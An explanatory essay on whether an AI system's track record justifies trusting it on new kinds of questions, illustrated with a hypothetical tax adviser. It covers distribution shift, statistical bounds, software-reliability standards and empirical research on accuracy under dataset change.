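# When an AI System's Past Accuracy Justifies Trusting It in a New Domain

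## What does it mean to trust a system because it has been right before?

A learned system, or model, is a computer program that engineers fit to example data rather than write rule by rule. Spam filters and the language models behind chatbots are learned systems. Even the engineers who build a large model can rarely explain how it arrives at a particular answer. People still rely on these systems, often because their earlier answers turned out to be right.

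A system's track record consists of the earlier answers that somebody checked and the share found correct. A good track record is evidence for trusting the system, but it is harder to rely on when the next question differs in kind from the checked ones. The system may do just as well on the new kind of question or much worse, and its answers may look equally fluent either way.

### How a learned system gets its score

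Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe the standard procedure. Developers collect examples, each of which pairs an input with its correct output: an email, say, with the label "spam" or "not spam". They then look for a function, a rule that turns any input into an output, that will label unseen emails as accurately as possible. "Accurately" has an exact meaning here. Suppose that emails of different sorts, with their correct labels, turn up with fixed probabilities. Those probabilities are the distribution, P. The accuracy of a function f is the chance that f gives the correct label to an example drawn at random from P:

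accuracy(f) = Pr[f(X) = Y], where the input X and its correct label Y come from P.

Nobody has every email, so developers have to estimate this number from a sample. They cannot use the same examples both to choose f and to test it, because a flexible enough function will fit any examples. Grote and his co-authors point out that a deep neural network (the type of learned system behind most recent AI) will closely fit even white noise, which contains no pattern, and then fail on fresh samples. Developers therefore fit the system to a training set and score it on a separate test set. If the test set is large, the score will probably be close to the true accuracy.

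This works only if the test set plays no part in fitting the model. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, warns that developers undermine the statistical guarantee just by trying many models on one test set and keeping the best. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that language models train on so much web text that an evaluator cannot know which material a model has already seen. (A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models.) One remedy is to keep the questions secret. *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), from the testing company Vals AI, scores models on 193 private questions, mostly about US corporate tax.

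All of this concerns a single distribution. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), a survey, defines a domain as data sampled from a distribution. In everyday terms, a domain is a kind of task or setting that questions come from. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) gives the example of cell images from several hospitals, where each hospital counts as a separate domain because the distribution of images differs, even though the subject is the same. "Tax" likewise covers many domains. A distribution includes the correct answers as well as the questions, so it can change even when people keep asking the same questions, as when a legislature changes a tax threshold.

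### The tax adviser

Suppose an AI adviser has been answering tax questions. Accountants read 2,000 of its answers in full and found nothing to correct in 1,900 of them, or 95%. Those questions came from employees asking about their own income tax. Now a partner in a firm that does business in New York and California has a question. Her firm pays a state tax that earns her a credit, and she wants to know whether each state will refund the part of the credit that exceeds her own tax bill. None of the 2,000 questions was of this kind. The adviser gives her a clear answer. Should she believe it?

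The adviser is hypothetical, and its record is better than most measured ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts AI models' performance at 60 to 90% in evaluations of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. In DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a test from Columbia University, nine models prepared US federal tax returns for 55 fictional taxpayers. The best model reached the correct final result on 81.8% of returns, but the highest rate for getting every graded field right was 64.0%. The top score on the Vals AI test is 77.64%, but that figure gives partial credit, and the same model met every requirement on only 49.22% of the questions. Accuracy figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as right. Both tests are demanding, though, so an adviser that handles routine questions from employees might well reach 95%.

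A system with a low average error rate can also be much less accurate on particular topics. DAPLab found that Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models it tested, made errors on the deduction for medical and dental expenses at 5.2 times its own average rate. At that ratio, an adviser that gets 5% of all questions wrong would get 26% wrong on its weak topic.

The partner's question is close to a real one that Vals AI put to 18 systems. One system met all 18 of the graders' requirements. Twelve, including Claude Opus 5, which came second on the test overall, scored zero because they missed a point that the graders treat as essential. For eleven of the twelve, that point was how New York treats a partner who receives credits from more than one firm. This result shows that a system near the top of the table can fail on a question that a lower-ranked one answers in full, though one question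 is not enough to establish how often this happens.

### The inference in premises

The reasoning that would lead the partner to believe the adviser goes like this:

1. Accountants checked 2,000 of the adviser's answers and found 1,900 right.
2. The new question is relevantly like the checked ones.
3. So the adviser's answer to the new question is probably right, with a chance of about 95%.

Two questions are relevantly alike if they are alike in whatever affects whether the adviser answers correctly. Questions that differ by only one word can still differ in this respect.

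In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky take a general version of the inference from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. If r% of all the Fs observed so far have been Gs, then the next F will be a G with a probability of roughly r%. Schurz adds the proviso that the only evidence about the next case must be that it is an F. Let F be "an answer from the adviser to a tax question" and G be "right". The partner also knows that her question concerns partnerships, on which nobody has checked the adviser. The proviso is therefore not met, and she cannot simply take 95% as the probability that the answer is right.

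*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) expresses this point as M(F) ∧ A → I, where measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, support an inference I about how well the models will perform. Without the assumptions, the measurements support no conclusions beyond the test. Spelda and Stritecky add that the system generalizes from training examples to test examples, and then a person generalizes from the test to the place of use. If the person's generalization is wrong, the measured accuracy won't hold there, however carefully the developers ran the test.

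The claim of similarity can fail because the questions have changed. This is usually called distribution shift, a difference between a system's training or test distribution and the one on which people use it. The questions, their correct answers or both may differ. Grote and colleagues mention the coronavirus, which mutated until many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics behind test scores, offers no guarantee once the distribution changes. But the lack of a guarantee isn't evidence that the adviser will get partnership tax questions wrong, and it may answer them well.

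According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, researchers in image recognition found that the ranking of models stayed much the same from one dataset to another, while their accuracy changed. The partner would take some comfort from knowing that the adviser beats its rivals, but she would still not know whether to file.

The system can also change while the questions stay the same. A vendor can replace the underlying model, connect a search tool or rewrite the standing instructions without changing the product's name. Whether the change helps or hurts, the old record then belongs to a different system. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) separates three things that people often group under one label: a base model's answers on a benchmark, the output of an application built on that model, and the work that remains after a human has reviewed it. Evidence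 about one of these is not yet evidence about the next. His example is legal research software, which vendors advertised as free of hallucinations (invented content) because it grounded its answers in retrieved documents. A later evaluation measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. A change can also improve results. In DAPLab's test, giving GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, access to official tax guidance raised its share of perfect filings by 7.3 percentage points.

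The remaining weak point is how the accountants chose which answers to check. Suppose they picked answers they could verify in five minutes and skipped the harder ones. Then 95% is the adviser's accuracy on easy-to-verify questions, and it may be too high even for employees, even if the kinds of question and the software stay the same. Choosing the cases at random would remove this problem, known as verification bias, but that takes time and money, and the accountants may be unable to verify some answers at all.

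The record of a system's past accuracy can also be flawed. Bramwell (2026), in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax found unreliable data on the performance of the chatbots that the IRS, the US tax authority, offers taxpayers. When the data are unreliable, nobody can justifiably claim even that the system has been right before.

### Hume's problem is a different one

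The partner's doubt is easy to confuse with a much older one about reasoning from past cases to new ones. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume asked why anyone who has eaten nourishing bread should expect the next loaf to nourish. The inference seems to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle and presents Hume's argument against it as a dilemma. Logic alone cannot establish the principle, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because every argument from experience already relies on it. Philosophers have proposed many ways out of the dilemma, though a good number think it cannot be solved.

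Hume's doubt applies equally to every prediction from past experience, whether the prediction is about bread, tomorrow's sunrise, the adviser's answer to an employee's next routine question, or its answer to the partner's. So the doubt gives her no reason to trust the adviser less on partnerships than on wages. If it were a reason to reject the adviser's answer, it would also be a reason to stop eating bread.

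She needs to know something more local. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences. One concludes that all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C because some do, and the other that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The inferences have the same form, but the first is so secure that chemistry textbooks rely on it, and the second is poor. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have uniform physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton concludes that facts about the particular subject justify every good induction, and he thinks this also disposes of Hume's problem. One can accept the lesson of the two examples while doubting that it disposes of Hume's problem.

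Whether "tax question" is more like "bismuth" or more like "wax" depends on tax law and on the adviser, and evidence can bear on it. Reynolds similarly separates questions about extending particular benchmark results from the problem of justifying induction in general, which he does not try to solve. He asks which result someone is extending, to which unobserved cases, and what evidence there is against the differences that could defeat the extension. Hume noticed that looks are a poor guide to such differences. He wrote that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same.

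### When the user cannot check the answer

The adviser's record would matter little if the partner could verify the answer herself by looking up the rules of both states. But people consult an adviser mostly because they can't do that, or can't do it easily. They then have to rely on the adviser's record, and they discover mistakes late, if at all. *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) notes that wrong answers from the IRS chatbots could lead taxpayers to file incorrect returns.

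The same ignorance makes it hard to judge whether the record applies. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, imagine a doctor who consults a model about a perplexing patient. The model has scored 95% on a medical diagnosis benchmark. The doctor wants to know how it has done on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on the causes of this patient's disease, which she is asking the model about. The partner has a similar problem. To tell whether her question resembles an employee's in the ways that matter, she would have to know how the two states treat partners, which is what she needs to find out.

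Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the doctor must look beyond the model's past performance to the process inside it that produces the answer. Their thought experiment slightly understates what she can do. She knows that the patient is unusual, which is already a reason to doubt that the 95% figure applies. She could also ask a colleague who knows the disease which earlier patients were comparable. That requires someone who knows more than the model does, and such people are becoming harder to find. The Max Planck Institute's essay observes that researchers are running out of ways to test new models whose abilities exceed those of the human evaluators.

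## What does a record of correct answers prove, and on what assumption?

In the tax example, accountants found 1,900 of the adviser's 2,000 answers correct. What that count proves depends on where the next question comes from. Statisticians usually assume that all the questions, checked and new, come from the same distribution and are independent, meaning that knowing one question doesn't help predict the others. If both assumptions hold, the record supports quite precise claims.

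### What follows if nothing changes

The share of correct answers in a random sample estimates the true accuracy, with a typical error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. For the adviser, that error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 2,000), or about half a percentage point. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times this amount on either side of the adviser's score, from about 94% to 96%. (The score is also 95%, but only by coincidence.) If many teams of accountants each checked their own random 2,000 answers and calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. Grote and colleagues point out that this guarantee holds only before anyone draws the sample. Any particular sample may mislead, although a large one rarely does.

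A score of 19 out of 20 is also 95%, but its interval runs from about 75% to almost 100%. Repeated questions also reduce the evidence, though this is harder to notice. Suppose the 2,000 questions came from 20 employees who each asked the same 100 questions in the same words, and the adviser always gives the same answer to the same wording. The accountants would then have only 100 independent results, and the interval would widen to roughly 91% to 99%.

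If the accountants had found no errors at all, the formula would give a typical error of zero, which is absurd. A different calculation works here. If each answer has a chance p of being wrong, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

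The upper bound on the error rate for 2,000 answers without an error is therefore about 0.15%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons for samples larger than 30. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a certain complication can rule out only rates above about 6%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. If an observer starts out knowing nothing about a program's reliability, and the program then runs for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of lasting another t₀. By the same reasoning, an adviser whose first 2,000 answers were all correct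 has about a 99.95% chance of getting the next one right, but only about an even chance of getting the next 2,000 all right.

### Why the figures do not reach another distribution

Two advisers could give identical answers to employees' questions, while one is always right about partnerships and the other always wrong. Accountants who check only employees' questions will record 1,900 correct answers out of 2,000 for both. That record is equally probable whether the partner is using the good adviser or the bad one, so no statistical method can use it to favour either. The same limit applies to a perfect record and the 3/n rule. The figures alone are compatible with any accuracy on partnership questions, from 0 to 100%.

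If partnership questions are uncommon, they can't lower the adviser's overall accuracy much. If they make up a tenth of future questions and the rest are like the old ones, overall accuracy will be between 85.5% and 95.5%. That range is useful to the vendor but not to the partner, because all her questions are about partnerships.

Evaluators of AI systems have begun to distinguish between the different claims a single score can support. According to ExecutiveGov, the US standards agency NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. The evaluator still has to decide which questions count as similar.

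### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Let x be a question and y its correct answer. The probability that the pair turns up can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x) = P(y) × P(x given y).

Each of the usual types of distribution shift is a change in one factor while its companion stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the mix of questions P(x) changes, but the correct answer to each question stays the same. Suppose the employer opens an office for senior staff, who ask more often about investments and less often about wages. The tax law is the same for everyone, but the adviser's accuracy will fall if it handles investments less well than wages. The partner's question is an extreme case because nobody had asked about partnerships before, although the law on them already existed.

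Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, P(y), while the cases that share an answer look the same as before. Suppose the adviser also screens finished tax returns for mistakes. It catches 70% of the faulty returns and correctly clears 98% of the sound ones. If 5% of returns are faulty, it is right 96.6% of the time. Then a confusing new form raises the faulty share to 20%, although the faulty returns look like earlier ones. Accuracy falls to 92.4%, even though the adviser still catches faulty returns and clears sound ones at the same rates.

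Concept shift is a change in P(y given x), the relation between inputs and answers. For example, a new tax threshold can change the correct answer to an old question. Tian (2024) calls this kind of change "posterior drift" in *Lecture 2*.

Real changes often combine several types, and the system can cause some of them itself. Grote and colleagues call this performativity. For instance, employees who see the adviser's good record on simple questions may start to bring it harder ones, which would make the old accuracy figure out of date.

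### When old results can be reweighted

Under covariate shift, an evaluator can sometimes correct the old figure without checking any new answers. The method is to count each old result more heavily if its kind of question is more common in the new setting, and less heavily if it is rarer. Formally, each result gets the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

Suppose the adviser answered 98% of 1,600 questions about wages correctly and 83% of 400 questions about investments, for a total of 1,900 correct answers out of 2,000, or 95%. In the new office, half the questions are about wages and half are about investments, so the reweighted accuracy is 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 83%, or 90.5%.

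This estimate is sound if the correct answers have not changed and the new office's investment questions resemble the old ones. The second condition is easy to overlook. If "investments" used to mean savings accounts and now means stock options, the evaluator needs finer categories, but each will contain fewer old results, which makes the estimate less certain. If half the new questions were about foreign pensions and the record held only ten of those, nine of them right, half of the estimate would rest on a 90% accuracy figure with a 95% interval from about 55% to almost 100%.

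The method cannot work for questions that never occurred, because there are no old results to count more heavily. The old probability of a partnership question, for example, is zero, so calculating its weight would require dividing by zero.

Reweighting can also correct for label shift, with the weights applied to the answers instead of the questions. The fall from 96.6% to 92.4% above was calculated this way. Reweighting can't correct for concept shift, because the old marks are out of date. The accountants could still save some work by asking the adviser the old questions again and marking its answers under the new law.

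### A limit on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what can be guaranteed when both the questions and the answers may differ. They studied systems that sort inputs into two classes, such as spam and not spam. Let h be the rule that the system has learned, S the source domain, where people have checked it, and T the target domain, where someone wants to use it. Then

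ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The left side is the rule's error rate in the target domain. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is the rule's error rate in the source domain, which we estimate from the record.

The second term measures how different the inputs are. For any two rules that the learning method could have produced, the fraction of inputs on which they disagree may differ between source and target. The divergence d is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of rules. Estimating it requires only a sample of questions from each domain, without answers. The full theorem has one more term to allow for the limited size of those samples. In practice, Ben-David and colleagues approximate the divergence by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The divergence is close to 0 if the classifier can do no better than guess, and reaches 2 if it separates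 them perfectly. The bound includes half the divergence, so at 2 it permits an error rate of 100%. Partnership questions are easy to tell from questions about wages, so the bound would probably be useless to the partner.

The last term, λ, is the sum of h*'s error rates in the two domains, where h* is the single rule with the lowest such sum.

The bound follows from adding up three facts. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher in the target domain than in the source domain. In the source domain, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong.

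Nobody can work out λ in advance, because it depends on the right answers in the new domain. Suppose employees in two states ask the same yes-or-no questions, but the right answers in the second state are always the opposite of those in the first. An adviser with a perfect record in the first state has a source error of 0, and the divergence is also 0 because the questions match. Yet the adviser will be wrong every time in the second state. λ accounts for all of that error. It equals 1, since any rule that gets a question right for one state gets it wrong for the other. If the two states had the same law, the source error and divergence would still be 0, but λ would be 0 too. To tell these two cases apart, the accountants have to look up at least some answers under the second state's law.

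Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in the cases that interest them. Whether a word is a noun or a review is favourable depends largely on general properties of the language, so one good rule should work for many kinds of text. That judgment is reasonable, but it comes from knowledge of language, not from the source record. Someone who knew that one state had copied another's tax code could make a similar judgment about tax. The theorem also assumes a learning method that chooses from a class of rules of limited flexibility, while deep learning, as Grote and colleagues note, often searches classes with no such limit. The partner cannot calculate an answer by putting the tax adviser's figures into the formula.

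### No free lunch, and the usual reply

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, seem to support a much broader doubt. Every learning method does equally well on inputs it has not seen when its results are averaged over all possible ways of assigning correct answers to inputs.

Suppose, for example, that the adviser has answered eight of ten yes-or-no questions correctly. The correct answers to the other two could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. Whatever the adviser replies, it gets both right in one of these four cases, one right in two of them, and neither right in the last. If all four cases are equally likely, its expected accuracy on the remaining two questions is 50%, just as it would be if it had got the first eight wrong.

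The usual reply is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible ones. If they were, the correct tax treatment of someone who earns $50,000 would not help predict the correct treatment of someone who earns $50,001. Tax law is more regular than that because legislators write rules that cover many cases at once. Most subjects people care about have some regularity of this kind, since otherwise trained systems would not do well on new test questions.

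The reply refutes the claim that past accuracy never carries over. It doesn't solve the partner's problem, because tax law can contain many regularities without the adviser having learned the ones that govern partnerships. After the reply, the theorems still support a point close to Norton's about bismuth and wax.

### How safety engineers use a record

Engineers who assess software for aircraft and chemical plants have dealt with the same inference for decades. They call the probabilities of different inputs in use the "operational profile". Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases must be statistically representative of operational use, and that a program's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. When they wrote, nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment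 from tests in another.

A small change in software's operational profile can be disastrous. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996, less than a minute into flight, after software reused from Ariane 4 failed on a velocity value too large for it to store. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, cite the accident as an example of such a change.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, nevertheless allows an engineer to claim that a component is "proven in use" instead of assessing it in the usual way. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) sets minimum requirements for the user, including recorded hours of use, a system for collecting failure data, records of every software revision and evidence that the new application is "clearly comparable". IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable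 electronic safety-related systems* (2016) allows such claims for existing software only at the two lowest of the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level sets a limit on a system's failure rate.

Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, criticises the standard for requiring only that the new use be "sufficiently similar", and invents a case to show the danger. A temperature sensor has run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure. That is ample for SIL 1, which allows one such failure in 100,000 hours. In the old plants, extreme heat was rare, and operators shut the plant down and restarted the software after each episode. The new plant is extremely hot for a few hours every day, and the sensor has new supporting chips that report more errors in such conditions. With no restart, the error log overflows, and the sensor fails about once every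 two weeks.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, conclude that the old and new input distributions must be identical, and stress that similarity is not enough. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode, which is switched on by a combination of inputs that never occurred in the old setting. If that combination occurs in a new setting, the software can fail repeatedly, even if the two settings match in every other respect. They admit that they cannot see how anyone could show in practice that the distributions are identical for an operating system.

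This standard would be too strict for the tax adviser. If one new question in 1,000 is of an unfamiliar kind and the rest turn up as before, the error rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, which hardly matters when it is already 5%. The same change could raise the failure rate a hundredfold for a shutdown system that may fail only once in 100,000 demands, so even a small change can invalidate a claim of a very low failure rate.

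### How much failure-free testing very low failure rates require

Even when the profile stays the same, testing cannot establish very low failure rates. According to Ladkin and Littlewood's figures, software must run for 300,000 hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 100,000 hours, as the 3/n rule implies. For 99% confidence, it must run for 460,000 hours.

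Some aircraft systems have to be far more reliable than that. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

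Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in the same year using Bayesian analysis. An observer without prior beliefs must see a system run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of running a billion more without failure. Strong prior beliefs can substitute for testing, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on them. An observer who expects a million hours without failure after testing for only a thousand must have more or less expected the million from the start.

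Daniels and Tudor think the whole approach is mistaken because it assumes that software has the same chance of success each time it runs. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without a failure for 35,040 hours, through 28 February 2020, and failed the next day. The 3/n rule would have put the chance of failure on that day at no more than about 0.2%. This is a good objection to applying the rule mechanically, but a weaker one to statistics, because the record contained no leap day and so did not represent the day the rule was applied to.

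Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still defended their earlier argument but denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show. Faster computers now allow much longer simulated tests. In their view, this leaves more of the doubt with the test equipment and with whatever decides that an output is correct. For the adviser, the accountants make that decision. If the accountants overlook half of all errors at random, 2,000 answers with no recorded error support an upper bound of 0.3% on the error rate instead of 0.15%. If they always overlook one kind of error, the record puts no limit on how often that kind occurs.

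## How much accuracy is lost when the data change, and can the loss be predicted?

In theory, an adviser that scores 95% on employees' questions could score anything from 0 to 100% on partnership questions. To see what happens in practice, researchers have trained large numbers of models on one dataset and tested them on another. Most of these experiments used image classifiers, and many predate today's language models, but they are still some of the best evidence that past accuracy carries over.

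### Accuracy on the line

For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each one on fresh examples from its training distribution (in-distribution data) and on examples from a different distribution (out-of-distribution data). Some models were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Their out-of-distribution tests included CIFAR-10.2, which other researchers had collected by closely following the original procedure, and copies of the original test photographs with artificial fog. Other models were tested on satellite images from later years or wildlife photographs from cameras in new places.

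When Miller and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the old, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models tested on CIFAR-10.2, R² was 0.997, meaning the line accounts for 99.7% of the variation in the models' results on the new data. R² was 0.996 for 219 models on a recreated test set for ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, and 0.984 for 162 models on the satellite images. Neural networks and much older methods fell on the same line. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved it along that line.

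The line is straight only after a rescaling called the probit transform. It replaces an accuracy p with z, the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and 95% becomes 1.645. The relation is then

z_new = a × z_old + b.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, report a and b for several of these shifts. For CIFAR-10.2, a is 0.768 and b is −0.287. A model with 95% accuracy on the old photographs therefore has a z_new of about 0.976, which converts back to 83.6%. The same calculation gives typical losses for other shifts:

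| What changed | Accuracy on old data | Accuracy the line implies on new data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, an earlier recreation of the CIFAR-10 test set | 95% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10.2, a later recreation | 95% | 83.6% |
| Artificial fog | 95% | 87.4% |
| Artificial snow | 95% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet-V2, a recreation of the ImageNet test set | 80% | 68.7% |
| Satellite images from later years | 60% | 53.1% |

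On these shifts, a model that did better on the old data nearly always did better on the new data, but accuracy itself fell. For a model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the error rate more than triples on CIFAR-10.2, from 5% to 16.4%, although the collectors had tried to make the new photographs like the old ones. Miller and colleagues note that people do about equally well on the original CIFAR-10 test set and its recreations, so a person who looked through both would have had little warning that the models' accuracy would drop.

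The partner needs the level, and a line measured for fog or satellite images doesn't give her a and b for partnership tax.

On some shifts, no line usefully related accuracy on the old data to accuracy on the new. The clearest case is Camelyon17, where models must detect tumours in images of breast tissue. The new images came from a hospital that had supplied no training data and that stained and scanned its slides differently. Models that scored 95% on the old hospitals' images scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new ones. The wildlife photographs were an intermediate case, with an R² of 0.881 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

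Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why a line might appear. It treats two classes as two round clouds of points, which a classifier separates with a flat boundary. In the new data, the distance between the clouds has changed by a factor α and their width by a factor γ, and both clouds have also shifted in a random direction. In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction almost never lines up with the direction a particular classifier uses to separate the classes. Every classifier then loses accuracy by the same rule, with a = α/γ and b close to 0. The measured values of b are mostly well below 0, so the theory is incomplete, but it suggests that the line can break if the change in the data is related to what the models have learned.

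### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Finding a and b normally requires correct answers from the new domain, which the partner lacks. Baek and colleagues avoided this requirement by measuring how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong. The agreement rates of pairs of neural networks fell on a line when the networks' accuracies did, and only then. The two lines had nearly the same a and b.

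Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no tax questions. The three pairs of advisers agree on 92%, 88% and 84% of employees' questions, and on 80%, 74% and 69% of a batch of partnership questions that nobody has marked. Converting all six figures to the probit scale and fitting a line through the three points gives a ≈ 0.84 and b ≈ −0.34. If one adviser is known to be 95% accurate on employees' questions, its z_new is 0.84 × 1.645 − 0.34, or about 1.04, so its estimated accuracy on partnership questions is 85%.

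Three points are too few to tell whether the relation is a line, and Baek and colleagues used at least 50 models for each shift. They also developed a more accurate version of the method, which uses how often each pair of models agrees on the new data. Its estimates were off by an average of 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.3 points on the satellite images. On the tissue images, where the relation was not a line, the average error was 5.5 points, though a user could have seen from the agreement rates that the estimate shouldn't be relied on.

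That warning can fail, as it did on CIFAR-10.2. The agreement rates there fell very close to a line (R² = 0.996), but that line differed from the accuracy line. For a model that scores 95% on the old data, the agreement line implies 87.6% accuracy on the new data, while the accuracy line implies 83.6%. A user without the correct answers would have seen no sign of this difference.

Nobody has fully explained why the two lines match. Baek and colleagues observed the match only for neural networks. Other kinds of classifier had agreement lines with a different slope or intercept.

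### When the better model does worse

Suppose a model is trained to tell cats from dogs, and most of the training photographs show cats indoors and dogs outdoors. The background is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but not in other settings. (Researchers usually call the underlying pattern a spurious correlation.) Suppose also that 90% of the old photographs are typical, meaning they fit this pattern, but only half of the new ones are. Model A is right on 98% of typical photographs and 40% of atypical ones, and model B on 95% and 60%. Model A is then more accurate on the old data (92.2% to 91.5%), but model B is more accurate on the new data (77.5% to 69%).

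In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) tested 500 models on typical and atypical images from each of several datasets. Plotting accuracy on atypical images against accuracy on typical ones produced a curve. Along part of it, models that did better on typical images did consistently worse on atypical ones. When the atypical images were merely rare and the data contained no shortcut, the probit transform straightened the curve.

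Shortcuts also make the agreement method less reliable. Models that rely on the same background make the same mistakes, so they still agree when they are wrong. Liang and colleagues found that agreement systematically overestimated accuracy on the data with shortcuts.

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that, under a combination of conditions, models with higher accuracy on the old data had lower accuracy on the new. In one experiment, they used satellite images in which the region partly predicted the correct label, and they corrupted labels at random with a probability of 0.5. Among models that had fitted every training label, including the false ones, old and new accuracy were inversely related. Without the false labels, the relation was positive, even though the region still partly predicted the label. It was also positive, though weaker, when training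 stopped before the models had memorised all the labels.

They explain the reversal with a classifier that adds up weighted features and chooses a class by the sign of the total. To memorise false labels, it has to give some weight to nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the task. Each weight may be too small to matter on the old data. If the new setting shifts many of these features in an unfavourable direction, however, the small effects add up. Under certain conditions on the weights and the shift, the chance that the shift flips a positive classification is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

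Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

Here k is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, τ and M are lower and upper bounds on the size of their weights, γ measures how strongly the shift pushes against those weights, σ is the shift's random spread, and C is the largest total the classifier gives to any input. (This γ is unrelated to the one in Miller and colleagues' theory.) If the other quantities stay fixed, Γ grows with k, and the chance of error approaches 1. In simulations with some false labels, more training data raised accuracy on the old distribution but lowered it on the new one, because there were also more false labels to memorise.

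*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found reversals in standard benchmarks without adding any label noise. Across 1,800 models that classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, accuracy on the old hospitals' images correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on images from a new source. But on 55,000 of the 71,433 new images, or 77%, the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models that were more accurate on the old images tended to be less accurate on these. The other 23% must have produced the positive overall trend. The correlation was also negative on about half of the new data in a set of online comments that models sorted into toxic and non-toxic, but on only 6% in a set of drawings and photographs.

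An algorithm searched for these subsets, and such a search can find odd patterns in any large dataset. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by checking the correlation on models they had not used in the search. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was close to zero on the most frequently misclassified images, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. In the X-rays, the reversed subset contained a larger share of patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. For most of the other datasets, nobody yet knows what the selected examples have in common. This makes the finding hard to act on, because a user would not know whether her own case belonged to such a group.

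The reversal also did not appear in vision-language models, which are trained on images and text from many sources. The researchers tested these models without further training. Even on the selected subsets, the models' accuracy on the old images correlated positively with their accuracy on the new ones, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues decline to call these models robust, because the training data may have included the benchmark images, or the old and new images may be equally unlike the training data.

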